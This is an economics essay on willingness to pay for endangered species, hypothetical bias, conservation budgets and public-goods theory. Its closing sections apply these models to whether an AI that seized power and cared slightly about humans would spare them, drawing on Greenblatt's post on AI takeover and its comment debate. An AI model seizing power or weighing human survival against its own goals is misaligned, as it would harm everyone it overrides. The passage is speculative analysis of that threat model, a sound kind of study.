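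Flores and Carson expected income elasticities of willingness to pay to usually be below one, even for luxuries. They also pointed out that estimates based on spending on travel to natural sites tend to fall below one, so the low figures are not limited to surveys. That answers McFadden's objection, though it doesn't show that the amounts people state are accurate.

It is also unclear whether the rich care more. Flores and Carson note that American opinion surveys since 1979 have found surprisingly little difference between income groups in support for major environmental programmes.

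### The main estimates

Kristrom and Riera (1996), in *Is the income elasticity of environmental improvements less than one?*, estimated this elasticity from several European datasets and found it below one with few exceptions. They saw a similar pattern in research on charitable giving, where the share of income donated falls as income rises. The comparison is useful because donors spend real money.

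In *Are there income effects on global willingness to pay for biodiversity conservation?*, Jacobsen and Hanley (2008) collected 145 estimates of willingness to pay from 46 contingent valuation studies on six continents. They chose studies in which existence value played a major part and left out those that surveyed only visitors. They found an income elasticity of willingness to pay of 0.38, whether they used respondents' incomes or their country's GDP per head.

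The figure is less reliable than this agreement suggests, partly because the two income measures are closely correlated. It also comes from equations with income as the only explanatory variable. When Jacobsen and Hanley added all the survey features, such as habitat type and form of payment, neither income measure had a statistically significant effect. When they kept only the two features that mattered, income was significant again, but only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

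Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2024) later ran a much larger analysis in *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital*. They used 861 pairs of average income and average WTP from 402 studies of ecosystem services, ranging from clean air to recreation, and found an elasticity of 0.79. The published version, *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (2025), used 735 pairs from 396 studies in 74 countries and found a lower elasticity of 0.59 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.72).

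Part of the drop came from studies that valued several sizes of the same improvement. The published version uses only the smallest, and including them all would raise the elasticity to 0.64. The rest presumably reflects a different statistical model with more adjustments for how the surveys differed. Some of the results for particular groups changed much more than the average:

| Group | 2024 version | Published version |
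|---|---|---|
| All estimates | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Biodiversity | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Europe | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Asia | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Lowest quarter of incomes | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Highest quarter of incomes | 1.27 | 1.91 |

The biodiversity figure barely changed, but it is twice Jacobsen and Hanley's. The adjustments may explain much of the gap. When Drupp and colleagues removed nearly all of them from their main equation, the elasticity for all ecosystem services fell to 0.38, the same as Jacobsen and Hanley's figure. Many of their biodiversity estimates also include the value of recreation or scenery, so they are a less precise guide to existence value.

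Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller (2025), in *Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods*, found income elasticities of WTP of 0.44 to 0.51 for individual species. For critically endangered species the elasticity was 1.135, which implies that doubling income would raise WTP by about 120 per cent. This is the only one of these results in which WTP rises faster than income. The difference makes sense if money can buy something that makes up for having fewer of a common animal, but not for losing the last of a rare one.

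### Comparing people, countries and years

These studies mix two kinds of comparison, and policy usually depends on a third. Researchers can compare richer and poorer people who answer the same survey, compare surveys from richer and poorer places, or follow one population as it grows richer. The answers need not agree, as these invented offers to protect a species show:

| | Poorer household's income | Its offer | Richer household's income | Its offer |
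|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $10,000 | $10.00 | $20,000 | $11.50 |
| Country B | $40,000 | $40.00 | $80,000 | $46.00 |

The income elasticity is 0.2 within each country but 1 between them. If incomes in Country A quadruple, its poorer household would offer about $13 under the first elasticity and $40 under the second. Which is right depends on whether people in Country B offer more because they are richer, or because they have different traditions, different wildlife or a government they trust to spend the money well.

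Comparisons within a survey avoid most of these differences, but they often find little effect of income. In Jacobsen and Hanley's data, 56 of the 145 estimates came from analyses that reported a significant effect of income, 39 from analyses that reported no significant effect, and 50 from analyses with no information on significance. One reason is that surveys measure income badly. Respondents usually tick a broad band, and they may disagree about whether to count tax or a partner's earnings. These errors tend to make the effect of income look smaller than it is. The economist Felix Schläpfer has suggested that respondents are also influenced by the prices in the questionnaire, so the answers of rich and poor people who see the same prices will be too similar.

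The elasticity may also change with income. Barbier, Czajkowski and Hanley (2017), in *Is the income elasticity of the willingness to pay for pollution control constant?*, used a survey about Baltic Sea pollution in several countries and found an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for people on low incomes and 0.6 to 0.7 for people on high incomes. In the global data, the estimate of 1.91 for the highest quarter of incomes also suggests that the elasticity rises with income, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 3. Splitting the same data at the median gives nearly equal elasticities for the two halves, 0.68 and 0.71.

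Hardly anyone has studied how the same population's WTP changes as its income changes. A few researchers have repeated a survey with the same population, but Drupp and colleagues report that these repeats mostly cover short periods and were not designed to study income. Average WTP stays fairly constant for up to five years and then changes, for reasons that such surveys can't separate. Forecasters therefore assume that people in poor countries, as they get richer, will behave like people in today's rich countries.

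### Rising relative prices

Governments need such forecasts because they compare benefits that arrive at different times. If a forest will still be there in 2060, a planner has to decide what people in 2060 would pay for it. Drupp and colleagues start from a standard formula for wellbeing, in which C is the quantity of things people buy and E the quantity of ecosystem services. It implies that

WTP for one more unit of E = k × (C / E)^(1/σ)

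where k is a constant. People will pay more for a unit of nature when they have more of everything else, and when there is less nature left. In this formula 1/σ is also the income elasticity of WTP, written ξ. If C grows at the rate g_C and E at the rate g_E, then WTP per unit grows at

relative price change = ξ × (g_C − g_E)

Between 1993 and 2016, world GDP per head grew by 1.82 per cent a year, while an average of five environmental indicators fell by 1.01 per cent a year. With ξ at 0.59, the relative price of ecosystem services rises by 0.59 × (1.82 + 1.01), or about 1.7 per cent a year. At that rate, forest benefits worth $100 this year would be worth about $165 in thirty years. The Dutch government uses a default increase of 1 per cent a year. The World Bank's 2021 accounts of national wealth included no increase, and Drupp and colleagues calculate that including one would raise the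 non-timber value of the world's forests by about 40 per cent. In Germany, Heckenhahn and Drupp (2022) estimated that the relative price had risen by more than 4 per cent a year in recent decades.

For species, the relative price change depends on whether people value survival or the number of animals. Of the five indicators, the Red List Index tracks extinction risk and fell by 0.42 per cent a year, while the Living Planet Index tracks the size of animal populations and fell by 2.84 per cent a year. With the biodiversity elasticity of 0.77, the relative price change is 1.7 per cent a year using the Red List Index and 3.6 per cent using the Living Planet Index. David, who cares whether species survive, should use the Red List Index. Carla might prefer the Living Planet Index, although it measures how many animals there are, not how they fare.

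Under the formula, people also respond equally strongly to income and to scarcity, because ξ multiplies both growth rates. Conte and colleagues argue that the wellbeing formulas in many policy models, which link these responses in simple ways, can't reproduce the patterns in their data on species. They add that WTP for one more animal doesn't have to rise as a species becomes scarcer. A more realistic formula might include a minimum level that nature must not fall below, such as the smallest population that can sustain itself. In Drupp and colleagues' version, the relative price rises steeply as nature declines toward that minimum.

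### Whether richer societies protect more

Economic growth might save endangered species if people pay more to keep them as they get richer. The best-known form of this idea is the environmental Kuznets curve, in which environmental damage first rises with a country's income and then falls past some turning point. Jacobsen and Hanley cite a 2005 study of 113 countries by McPherson and Nieswiadomy, who found signs of such a curve for threatened mammals and birds.

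The study compared countries, so it can't show that any one of them will follow the curve as it gets richer. The idea also suits pollution better than extinction, because a polluted river can become clean again but a species that dies out before the turning point doesn't come back. And a country's list of threatened species can shrink through extinctions as well as recoveries.

Higher WTP doesn't guarantee protection, even where governments act on it, because the gains from development may grow faster. Suppose people would pay $120 million to keep a forest, and clearing it for farmland is worth $100 million, so the government protects it. If incomes double, an income elasticity of 0.59 raises WTP to $181 million. But if demand for the farmland's products rises in proportion to income, clearing the forest becomes worth $200 million, and the government allows it.

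Scarcity can reverse the result. If a fifth of all such forest has disappeared in the meantime, WTP for this one rises to $206 million under the formula above, and it is worth keeping. A society like this starts to protect its forests when it gets rich, but only after losing many of them, along with any species that lived nowhere else. Krutilla was more hopeful because he expected technology to provide substitutes for timber and ore. If it does, the gains from development will grow slowly and the forest may never be in danger.

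Growth rates for 1993 to 2016 imply that average income rose by about half. At an elasticity between 0.59 and 0.77, that alone should have raised WTP by roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Over the same period, the Red List Index fell by about 9 per cent and the Living Planet Index by nearly half, although a small share of species accounts for much of the latter's fall. Rising incomes were not enough to prevent these losses, though the averages don't show that growth caused them or that they would have been smaller without it.

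### How far the data reach

The average income across the 735 estimates is about $38,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about $27,000, so most of the incomes probably lie between $11,000 and $65,000. Each income figure is the average for a whole survey, which hides very rich respondents. The data also include few very poor people. Only 35 of the estimates come from Africa, and Jacobsen and Hanley had difficulty finding any studies of existence value in poor countries.

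The choice of elasticity makes a modest difference within that range but a very large one far outside it. If a household earning $38,000 would pay $100 to protect a species, then at a thousand times that income it would pay about $1,400 with an elasticity of 0.38, $5,900 with 0.59 and $20,400 with 0.77. With the figure of 1.91 for the highest incomes, it would pay $54 million, more than its new income of $38 million. So an elasticity that high can't hold indefinitely, and the surveys don't show where it would stop, whether for a billionaire or for an AI with vast resources.

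## What is actually spent on species, compared with what people say

Most of the sums in those studies were answers to survey questions, and nobody had to pay them. Economists can check such answers by asking some people what they would pay and asking others to actually pay. They can also look at what governments spend on species, since people pay for it through their taxes.

### Stated and real payments

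The simplest experiments put the same request to two similar groups, one hypothetically and one for real. Researchers then calculate

hypothetical bias ratio = mean stated payment / mean real payment

A ratio of 1 means that people pay what they say they would.

In *Which response format reveals the truth about donations to a public good?*, Brown, Champ and colleagues (1996) compared two ways of asking for donations, using both hypothetical and real payments. Some people named their own figure, and others said yes or no to a stated amount. The form of the question affected the results far more when the payment was hypothetical. This may explain why far more people in Exxon's oil spill survey said yes to $1,000 a year than named a figure that high.

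In *Using donation mechanisms to value nonuse benefits from public goods*, Champ, Bishop and colleagues (1997) studied donations towards removing old roads near the Grand Canyon. They argued that real donations set a lower bound on what a public good is worth to people. Suppose Helen values the removal of the roads at $30. She might give only $10 and hope that others will pay the rest, but she has no reason to give $40. The argument holds if she gives only for the sake of the canyon. But if she gives $8 of her $10 for the satisfaction of giving, known as "warm glow", removing the roads may be worth only $2 to her, and her gift overstates its value.

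Champ and her colleagues also asked people who had pledged a hypothetical donation how certain they were that they would give. They found this a promising way to distinguish those who would donate from those who would not. A researcher can then count only the confident pledges, as Mullarkey and Bishop did in their wetland survey.

Reviews that pool many such experiments mostly find that people say they would pay about twice what they actually pay. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) combined 131 studies and found a factor of two, according to the university's summary, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018). *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* found the same factor in 462 observations from 87 studies. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* found a higher average ratio, 3.2, in 159 comparisons from 50 papers.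 A few extreme experiments can raise these averages substantially. The median ratio in an older set of 83 comparisons from 28 studies was only 1.35.

If these ratios apply to whales, the $73 a year that American households said they would pay for the North Pacific right whale would fall to $54 at a ratio of 1.35, $37 at 2 and $23 at 3.2. It is uncertain whether they apply, because the pooled experiments include products that people could take home, and nobody has actually billed households for the recovery of a whale.

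Hypothetical bias doesn't necessarily explain why offers respond so little to numbers. If everyone overstates by the same factor k, scope elasticity stays the same, because

ln(kW₂ / kW₁) = ln(W₂ / W₁)

The elasticity changes if people instead add a fixed sum to every answer. Suppose the mall shoppers, who offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000, had each added $70 they would never pay. Their real offers would be $10 and $18, and the elasticity would rise from 0.02 to 0.13, which is still a weak response to a hundredfold increase in birds.

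### What American governments spend

Congress requires an annual account of what federal and state agencies spend on each species that the Endangered Species Act protects. The latest, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Federal and State Endangered and Threatened Species Expenditures Fiscal Year 2022* (2026), covers the year to September 2022. The total was $834.8 million, including about $80 million for land. That is roughly $6.40 per American household, or about 0.003% of US GDP.

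Brown and Flesher (2024), in *America spends $1.2 billion a year on endangered species*, reported a much higher figure from earlier data. But the Service warns against reading a trend into its totals, because the number of agencies that report and how they count spending change from year to year. Only 26 states reported any spending on individual species for 2022. The Service doesn't verify what agencies send it, and its totals leave out spending on lawsuits and many ordinary salaries.

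The next table sets spending on three kinds of animal against what households told researchers they would pay. It assumes 131 million households.

| Animal | Stated WTP per household per year | Reported spending per household in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific salmon and steelhead | $81 | $2.74 |
| Northern spotted owl | $65 | 7 cents |
| North Pacific right whale | $73 | About 1 cent at most |

The whale is not among the 80 highest-funded entries, so agencies reported spending no more than $1.4 million on it. Hypothetical bias is far too small to explain the gap. Even if people overstated their WTP for the whale by a factor of 3.2, they would still pay about 2,000 times what the government spent.

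Actual spending and stated willingness to pay measure different things. A programme's budget depends on what the work costs, just as a shopper who would pay $10 for a loaf still pays $2 if that is the price. Beyond some point, extra money may not produce more whales. Public budgets also leave out much of the cost of protecting a species, such as the cost of slower voyages to shipping companies and the profit lost by developers who can't build. Some of the salmon surveys covered only one state, whose residents may value the fish more than other Americans do.

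Low spending shows that survey answers are a poor guide to what a society will give up through its government, but it doesn't prove that the answers were false. A survey finding that households would pay $73 each doesn't lead any agency to collect that amount.

### Which species get the money

About half of the 2022 spending in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's ranking, excluding spending on land, went to 20 of the more than 1,600 entries. Eighteen of the 20 are fish. An entry may be a whole species or only one population, which is why steelhead, a trout that migrates to the sea, appear many times.

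| Group | Spending, excluding land | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All fishes | $456.9 million | 61% |
| Pacific salmon and steelhead alone | $358.4 million | 48% |
| Reptiles | $31.3 million | 4% |
| Flowering plants | $22.6 million | 3% |
| Amphibians | $13.0 million | 2% |
| Insects | $8.7 million | 1% |
| Snails | $4.2 million | 0.6% |
| Spiders and their relatives | $0.06 million | 0.01% |

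The steelhead of the middle Columbia River received the most money, $42.2 million, while the median entry received just under $20,000. *Rhododendron chapmanii*, the shrub that Rolston used to explain why extinction matters, received $45,000, and the Delhi Sands flower-loving fly received $500. Agencies reported no spending on 225 of the 1,850 protected domestic species.

Some of these figures reflect bookkeeping. Dozens of Hawaiian plants received exactly $9,500 each, which suggests that an office divided a sum equally among them. The Kauai ʻōʻō, a bird last recorded in the 1980s, received $13,500.

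Metrick and Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, examined which traits attract protection and money. They compared "scientific" traits, such as how endangered a species is and how few close relatives it has, with "visceral" ones, such as physical size and whether people consider it a higher form of life. The visceral traits had much more influence on the government's decisions, and its priorities differed greatly from those given by Weitzman's Noah's Ark formula.

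The 2022 figures are partly consistent with this. Of the 20 entries that received the most money, 15 were in the less serious "threatened" category and five were "endangered". The manatee received $8.1 million, nearly as much as all the protected insects together, while the endangered Morro Bay kangaroo rat received $7,900.

Looks don't explain the spending on salmon, though. People catch and eat salmon, and many of the most expensive populations have to get past hydroelectric dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers. Agencies other than the Fish and Wildlife Service accounted for 88 per cent of the spending on fishes. Much of the largest item in the American budget for endangered species therefore goes to animals that people use, in rivers where dams cause damage and create an obligation to repair it. It would be a mistake to treat all of this spending as evidence of existence value.

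Size may also affect spending because a grizzly bear needs more land than a beetle, so it can cost more to protect even if officials care about both equally. Agencies report this spending only for species already on the list. If officials list appealing animals more readily, the unappealing ones that reach the list may be in unusually serious trouble, and comparing only listed species could misstate the effect of appeal. Borck, who repeated the analysis with more recent and complete data, proposed a model that accounts for this selection.

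### What the world spends

Nobody keeps a comparable account of worldwide spending on species. The nearest figures are regular estimates by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which cover nature in general. UNEP's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) uses data for 2023. According to Down To Earth's *Every US dollar invested in protecting nature is matched by $30 spent*, it puts investment in "nature-based solutions" at $220 billion a year and finance that directly harms nature at $7.3 trillion, about 33 times as much.

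Nature-based solutions include restoring wetlands to reduce flooding and planting trees to store carbon. Some of that $220 billion would be worth spending even if nobody cared about any species.

In the 2022 Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, governments set goals of raising at least $200 billion a year for biodiversity by 2030 and cutting subsidies and other incentives that harm it by at least $500 billion a year. The next table expresses these amounts as shares of world output, which was roughly $106 trillion in 2023. One millionth of that, $106 million, is a useful benchmark because some people argue that a superintelligence would spare humanity if even a millionth of its concern were for us.

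| Yearly amount | Share of world output | In millionths |
|---|---|---|
| US spending on protected species, $0.83 billion | 0.0008% | 8 |
| Aid for nature that rich countries promised by 2025, $20 billion | 0.02% | 190 |
| The framework's funding target, $200 billion | 0.19% | 1,900 |
| Nature-based solutions, $220 billion | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| The framework's target for cutting harmful incentives, $500 billion | 0.47% | 4,700 |
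| Finance that harms nature, $7.3 trillion | 6.9% | 69,000 |

American agencies alone spend about eight millionths of the world's output on species the United States protects. This is tiny but well above the benchmark, and species still go extinct.

The $220 billion doesn't mean that governments have met their $200 billion target, since the two figures count different things. In October 2026 governments met in Yerevan, Armenia, for the first global review of the framework. A UN assessment had already found them falling short on 22 of the 23 targets (Dwyer 2026, *COP17*). The main indicators showed 0 per cent progress towards halting extinctions caused by people, although 70 per cent of countries had addressed at least half of that target's requirements.

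The UN Biodiversity Conference adopted the Yerevan Pathway, a plan whose priorities up to 2030 include more money for poorer countries and faster cuts to harmful subsidies. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists nearly $2 billion in new funding, including $500 million through a Species Recovery Alliance. If governments and donors spent the whole $2 billion in one year, it would cover 1 per cent of the yearly target.

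### Recoveries

Spending can prevent extinctions. Martha Williams, then director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, told Congress in 2023 that the Endangered Species Act had "prevented the extinction of hundreds of species" (*ESA at 50*). Her agency enforces the Act, and any such number depends on a judgement about which species would otherwise have died out, but there is little doubt about some individual species.

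The California condor was Bishop's example for the safe minimum standard. By 1982 only 22 birds remained. Biologists later caught the last wild birds and bred them in captivity, and there are now more than 500 condors. In 2022 agencies reported spending about $940,000 on them, or less than one cent per American household. That total includes spending on populations released in Arizona, Utah and the Pacific Northwest.

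The American alligator has recovered so fully that the government lists it only because people could mistake it for a rarer relative. Spending contributed to the recovery, but much of it came from limits on hunting, which cost the government little.

### Why extinction continues

If people care about species and protecting them can be so cheap, the continuing losses need an explanation. Indifference is part of it, but species would die out even if everyone cared about them.

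One reason countries spend less on species than people say they are worth is free-riding. Suppose that each dollar spent on a migratory bird brings 30 cents' worth of benefit to each of ten countries. If every country spends a dollar, each receives $3 in benefits, for a net gain of $2. But a country gets back only 30 cents from each dollar it spends, and it benefits from the others' spending even if it spends nothing. Each therefore does best by letting the others pay, even though all ten value the bird.

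The talks in Yerevan were much like this. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that rich countries had missed their promise of $20 billion a year, and that the hardest argument was about who should pay. Some large economies wanted more countries on the list of donors. The compromise lets countries wanting to join "signal interest" in confidential talks. In 2024 governments agreed to a separate fund to pay communities for genetic resources taken from nature, but two years later it was still nearly empty. A company that uses those resources benefits whether or not it contributes, and it may place little value on any one species, as Costello and Ward's estimates for drug research suggest.

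Another reason is that most species losses are side effects of farming, fishing, building and trade. The main causes are changes in the use of land and sea, overexploitation, climate change, pollution and invasive species, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). Suppose a farmer can make $1,000 by clearing a wood that holds the last colony of a beetle, and that ten million people would each pay one cent to save the beetle. Together they value it at $100,000, a hundred times the farmer's profit. But none of them will bother to send a cent, and most have never heard of the beetle, so the farmer clears the wood.

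A law can forbid the clearing, but a landowner who finds an endangered species may then lose the right to develop the land. An article from Resources for the Future explains that this gives owners a reason to hide what they know or even to "shoot, shovel, and shut up". To make finding a species less of a loss, the article recommends paying owners who protect or report it, backed by penalties for those who behave badly.

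Free-riding and side effects don't explain every loss. Some species live on land that is worth more as a farm or an oil field than the people who care about the species would pay to keep it wild, even if they all paid their full share.

Spending that harms nature is also far larger than spending that protects it. The ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* attributes $4.9 trillion of the $7.3 trillion in harmful finance to private sources, mostly in a few sectors such as energy, utilities and industry. The other $2.4 trillion or so comes from governments and is 11 times global investment in nature-based solutions. The comparison is rough, because a dollar invested in a power company does less harm than a dollar of conservation does good. But it shows how little conservation can achieve if the rest of the economy doesn't change. Redirecting 3 per cent of the harmful finance would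 double the money for nature-based solutions.

Governments find it easier to add a programme than to withdraw a subsidy. Many countries have set targets for rewarding helpful behaviour, but the Convention on Biological Diversity reports that far fewer have committed to reducing harmful subsidies. Voters who value the fish are unlikely to notice that a fishing fleet gets subsidised fuel, but the fleet's owners would notice at once if they lost the subsidy and would probably campaign to get it back.

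Most of the money goes to a few species. The alligator isn't in danger, but agencies spent $2.1 million on it in 2022, almost a quarter of what they spent on all protected insects in the United States. Many species are never listed, and the official account doesn't cover spending on them. Surveys show that the public also prefers appealing animals, so raising more money from the public wouldn't necessarily help species like the Delhi Sands fly.

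## Many small values added together, compared with one agent's weak preference

American spending on protected species is only about $6.40 per household each year, but it adds up to more than $800 million. Small individual values can determine what a society does because so many people hold them. If an agent cares just as little but acts alone, its weak preference isn't added to anyone else's.

### Adding up what people would pay

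Economists judge whether a public good is worth providing by adding together what everyone would pay for it. Paul Samuelson set out the rule in 1954, in a theory that Samuelson himself traced back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a lecture by the economist Theodore Bergstrom, explains it with two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, who are choosing how big a flat to rent. Suppose Cecil would give up $6 a month for one more square foot, Dorothy would give up $5, and the landlord charges $10. Neither would pay for it alone, but both gain if Cecil pays $5.50 and Dorothy pays $4.50. They should keep adding space until what they would jointly pay for another square foot falls to what it costs:

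MWTP₁ + MWTP₂ + … + MWTPₙ = cost of one more unit

Here MWTP (marginal willingness to pay) is what each person would give for one more unit.

A species either survives or dies out, so a simpler version of the rule fits it better. Bergstrom applies this version to buying a car. The purchase can make both flatmates better off if, and only if,

WTP₁ + WTP₂ + … + WTPₙ > total cost

If each of 130 million households would pay $20 to save a species, saving it is worth up to $2.6 billion. A programme that costs $1 billion easily passes a cost-benefit test. An equal tax would take $7.69 from each household and leave it $12.31 better off. In a country of 1,000 households, each also willing to pay $20, the total would be $20,000, and the species would probably die out.

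### The minority who care a great deal

Households can differ widely in what they would pay, even when the average is $20. Suppose 5 per cent of households would pay $305 and the rest would pay $5. The total is still $2.6 billion, but about three-quarters of it comes from the 5 per cent. In a referendum on the equal tax of $7.69, 95 per cent of households would vote no, although the programme is worth more than twice its cost. The government could make everyone better off by charging most households $4 and the 5 per cent about $78. To do that, it would have to know which households valued the programme highly, and those households would have a reason to hide it.

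Values in the *Exxon Valdez* survey were uneven in this way. The two estimates of the mean are about $54 and $79 per household, and the small minority who would have paid more than $250 account for at least $22 of each.

People with this much at stake can influence policy in ways that a vote doesn't measure. Someone who values a species at $305 has a reason to join a charity, write to a legislator or help pay for a lawsuit, while someone who values it at $5 will probably do none of these. The majority, whose preferences are weak, also affect policy because they rarely bother to oppose a small tax that the minority has campaigned for.

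### When one agent owns everything

Samuelson's sum also depends on who has the money. *Allocation and Distribution* (Bergstrom, 2002) gives an example in which Claude cares more than Dorothy about a good they share. The efficient choice is to spend two-thirds of their joint wealth on the shared good if Claude has all the money left over for private spending, but only half if Dorothy has it, even though their tastes are the same in both cases. Similarly, if an agent that hardly cared about species came to own nearly everything, the total willingness to pay for them could collapse even though everyone else cared as much as before.

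Such an agent would have no keen minority to campaign for the species, but it would have no free-riding either. If one person owned the wood with the last beetles and valued them at $100,000, that owner would leave it standing rather than clear it for $1,000, while an owner who valued them at one cent would clear it.

Free-riding would return if there were several powerful agents. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discusses this in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), a post about how many people would die if AIs seized power. He thinks that AIs with a slight wish to keep people alive might fail to do so if they were racing one another to expand, couldn't coordinate, and sparing people would take a substantial share of any one AI's resources.

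A household with an income of $80,000 that pays $20 gives up 0.025 per cent of its income. If 130 million such households each pay $20, they give up $2.6 billion, which is also 0.025 per cent of their combined income. A single agent with that combined income would match them by giving the same share. So the number of people who care matters only if one agent's willingness to pay grows more slowly than its income.

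### Four ways to care a little

A weak preference here means a real preference that its holder would give up little to satisfy. Knowing that an agent has one is not enough to predict what it will do when it is rich. Suppose four agents mainly want to build telescopes but also care a little about a species of whale. Let R be an agent's resources, c the amount needed to preserve the species, and x what remains for telescopes.

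The fixed-share agent divides its budget. If z is what it spends on the whales, it maximises

U = (1 − s) ln x + s ln z

and the best choice is z = sR. This has the same form as the formula for Helen's donations to bears. With s at one millionth, the agent spends $1,000 when it has $1 billion and $10 million when it has $10 trillion. Its generosity comes from a strong assumption, since ln z falls without limit as z approaches zero. Spending nothing would be infinitely bad for this agent, however small s is.

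The linear agent compares what each dollar achieves:

U = x + az, with a below 1

If a is 0.999, a dollar spent on whales is worth 99.9 per cent as much to the agent as a dollar spent on telescopes. The agent still spends every dollar on telescopes, whether it has $1 billion or $10 trillion, because telescopes are always slightly better value.

The logarithmic agent gains a fixed amount, b, if the whales survive, and gets less from each extra telescope as it builds more:

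U = ln x + b if the whales survive, and ln x if they don't

It pays when ln(R − c) + b is greater than ln R, which means

c / R < 1 − e^(−b)

For small b, the right-hand side is almost exactly b. If b is one millionth and saving the whales costs $1 million, the agent saves them once it has more than about $1 trillion. With less than that, it values the telescopes it would give up more than the whales.

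The fixed-price agent also gains a fixed amount from the whales, but each telescope is worth as much to it as the last:

U = x + b if the whales survive, and x if they don't

A single agent with a weak preference for saving the whales pays only if the cost, c, is less than the value it places on their survival, b. If b is $500,000 and saving the whales costs $1 million, the agent lets them die out however rich it is. If saving them costs $400,000, the agent does so as soon as it can afford to.

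The next table compares the four when preservation costs $1 million.

| Agent | Most it would pay with $1 billion | Most it would pay with $10 trillion | Whales survive at $10 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-share (s = one millionth) | $1,000 | $10 million | Yes |
| Linear (a = 0.999) | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Logarithmic (b = one millionth) | $1,000 | $10 million | Yes |
| Fixed-price (b = $500,000) | $500,000 | $500,000 | No |

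The fixed-price agent would pay 500 times as much as the logarithmic agent when each has $1 billion, but only a twentieth as much when each has $10 trillion. An observer who watched both agents only while they were fairly poor would wrongly expect the fixed-price agent to be the one that saves the whales.

The logarithmic agent would pay up to $10 million for the whales, but it spends only the $1 million they cost. Both it and the fixed-price agent will look for the cheapest thing that counts as survival. A commenter on Greenblatt's post makes a similar point by comparing an AI that wants living humans to someone who satisfies a wish for a pet with a plush toy.

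### When preservation costs more as the agent gets richer

Protecting the whales in the table costs $1 million regardless of how rich the agent is. But a richer agent may have better uses for the sea they live in, or may have to delay a larger project to protect them. Greenblatt expects that an AI that spared humans would lose resources mainly through a delay of this kind, and puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

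If the cost is a constant fraction k of the agent's resources, then c = kR. The logarithmic agent pays when k is less than about b, so getting richer no longer helps the whales but doesn't hurt them. The fixed-price agent pays when

kR < b

so getting richer can doom them. With k at one billionth and b at $500,000, it saves the whales when it has $100 trillion, because they cost only $100,000. When it has $1 quadrillion, they cost $1 million and it lets them go. The whales cost the same share of its resources in both cases.

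### Peaches and apples

Greenblatt's post started an argument about which of these agents a slightly caring AI would resemble. A commenter saw "a fallacy" in inferring that an AI that cares slightly would spend a slight percentage of its resources. If preserving the Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the fraction would be tiny, but the AI could still do a great deal with that galaxy's hundred billion stars.

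The commenter compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the budget on apples. Even a shopper who likes some variety might be content with their five favourite fruits and never buy the tenth. So the commenter thought Greenblatt had implicitly assumed that the AI would get sharply diminishing returns from its other goals or have a taste for variety.

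Greenblatt denied assuming either. By a small amount of caring he meant being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He would describe the shopper as having a slight preference for apples, which is different. His test was whether an agent that learns it is far richer than it thought is still willing to give up the same fraction. He predicted a kind of caring that passes this test, and agreed that other kinds would be swamped by the size of the universe.

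Under this definition there is no fallacy, because "caring" includes being willing to pay a fraction. But the definition doesn't settle whether an AI would care in that way. The shopper is a linear agent, while Greenblatt's AI behaves like the logarithmic one.

Greenblatt is also right that this behaviour doesn't require diminishing returns. Suppose the telescope builder maximises

U = x(1 + b) if the whales survive, and x if they don't

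Its thousandth telescope is worth as much as its first, but every telescope is worth slightly more in a world with whales. It saves the whales when c/R is less than b/(1 + b), which is almost exactly b when b is small. Diminishing returns aren't sufficient either. An agent that maximises ln(x + b) gets less from each additional telescope, but it saves the whales only when b is greater than c, just like the fixed-price agent. The choice depends on whether the value of the whales keeps pace with the value of everything else the agent could have.

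The commenter accepted that relative caring describes some human behaviour and might describe a mind made up of competing parts, where a part with a billionth of the influence might get a billionth of the budget. But the commenter thought relative caring was a poor description of a typical agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns to choose whatever earns the most reward.

Another commenter objected more strongly, reading Greenblatt as claiming that a superintelligence would have human-like scope insensitivity. The commenter thought this very unlikely because insensitivity to quantity would badly damage a mind's other abilities. But the telescope builder with U = x(1 + b) counts telescopes perfectly, so relative caring need not make an agent worse at its main task. It is harder for Greenblatt to explain why training would produce this kind of agent rather than one willing to give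 up only a fixed number of telescopes.

He answered by pointing out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources if leaving them alone meant giving up so little. He expects AIs to have some similar respect for what existing beings want. The comparison is reasonable, but it relies on a moral objection to killing people, which is much stronger than most people's concern for an obscure species. A critic in the same discussion replied that people are only one example, and that minds formed in other ways should have different desires.

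### Slight caring over many decisions

The first commenter also described an AI that chooses imperfectly, sometimes picking an option it values less. In a common model of such choices, the probability of an option with value v is

P = e^v / (sum of e^v over all the options)

A chooser that values a peach at 5 and an apple at 0.05 still picks the apple about 0.7 per cent of the time. But if getting an apple takes three decisions, and the chooser can switch to a peach at each one, it ends up with an apple only about once in 3 million attempts. The commenter argued that preserving the Earth would take many steps, and that an AI would have many chances to change its mind. An AI that says it would spare the Earth when asked for a quick answer might therefore hardly ever do so.

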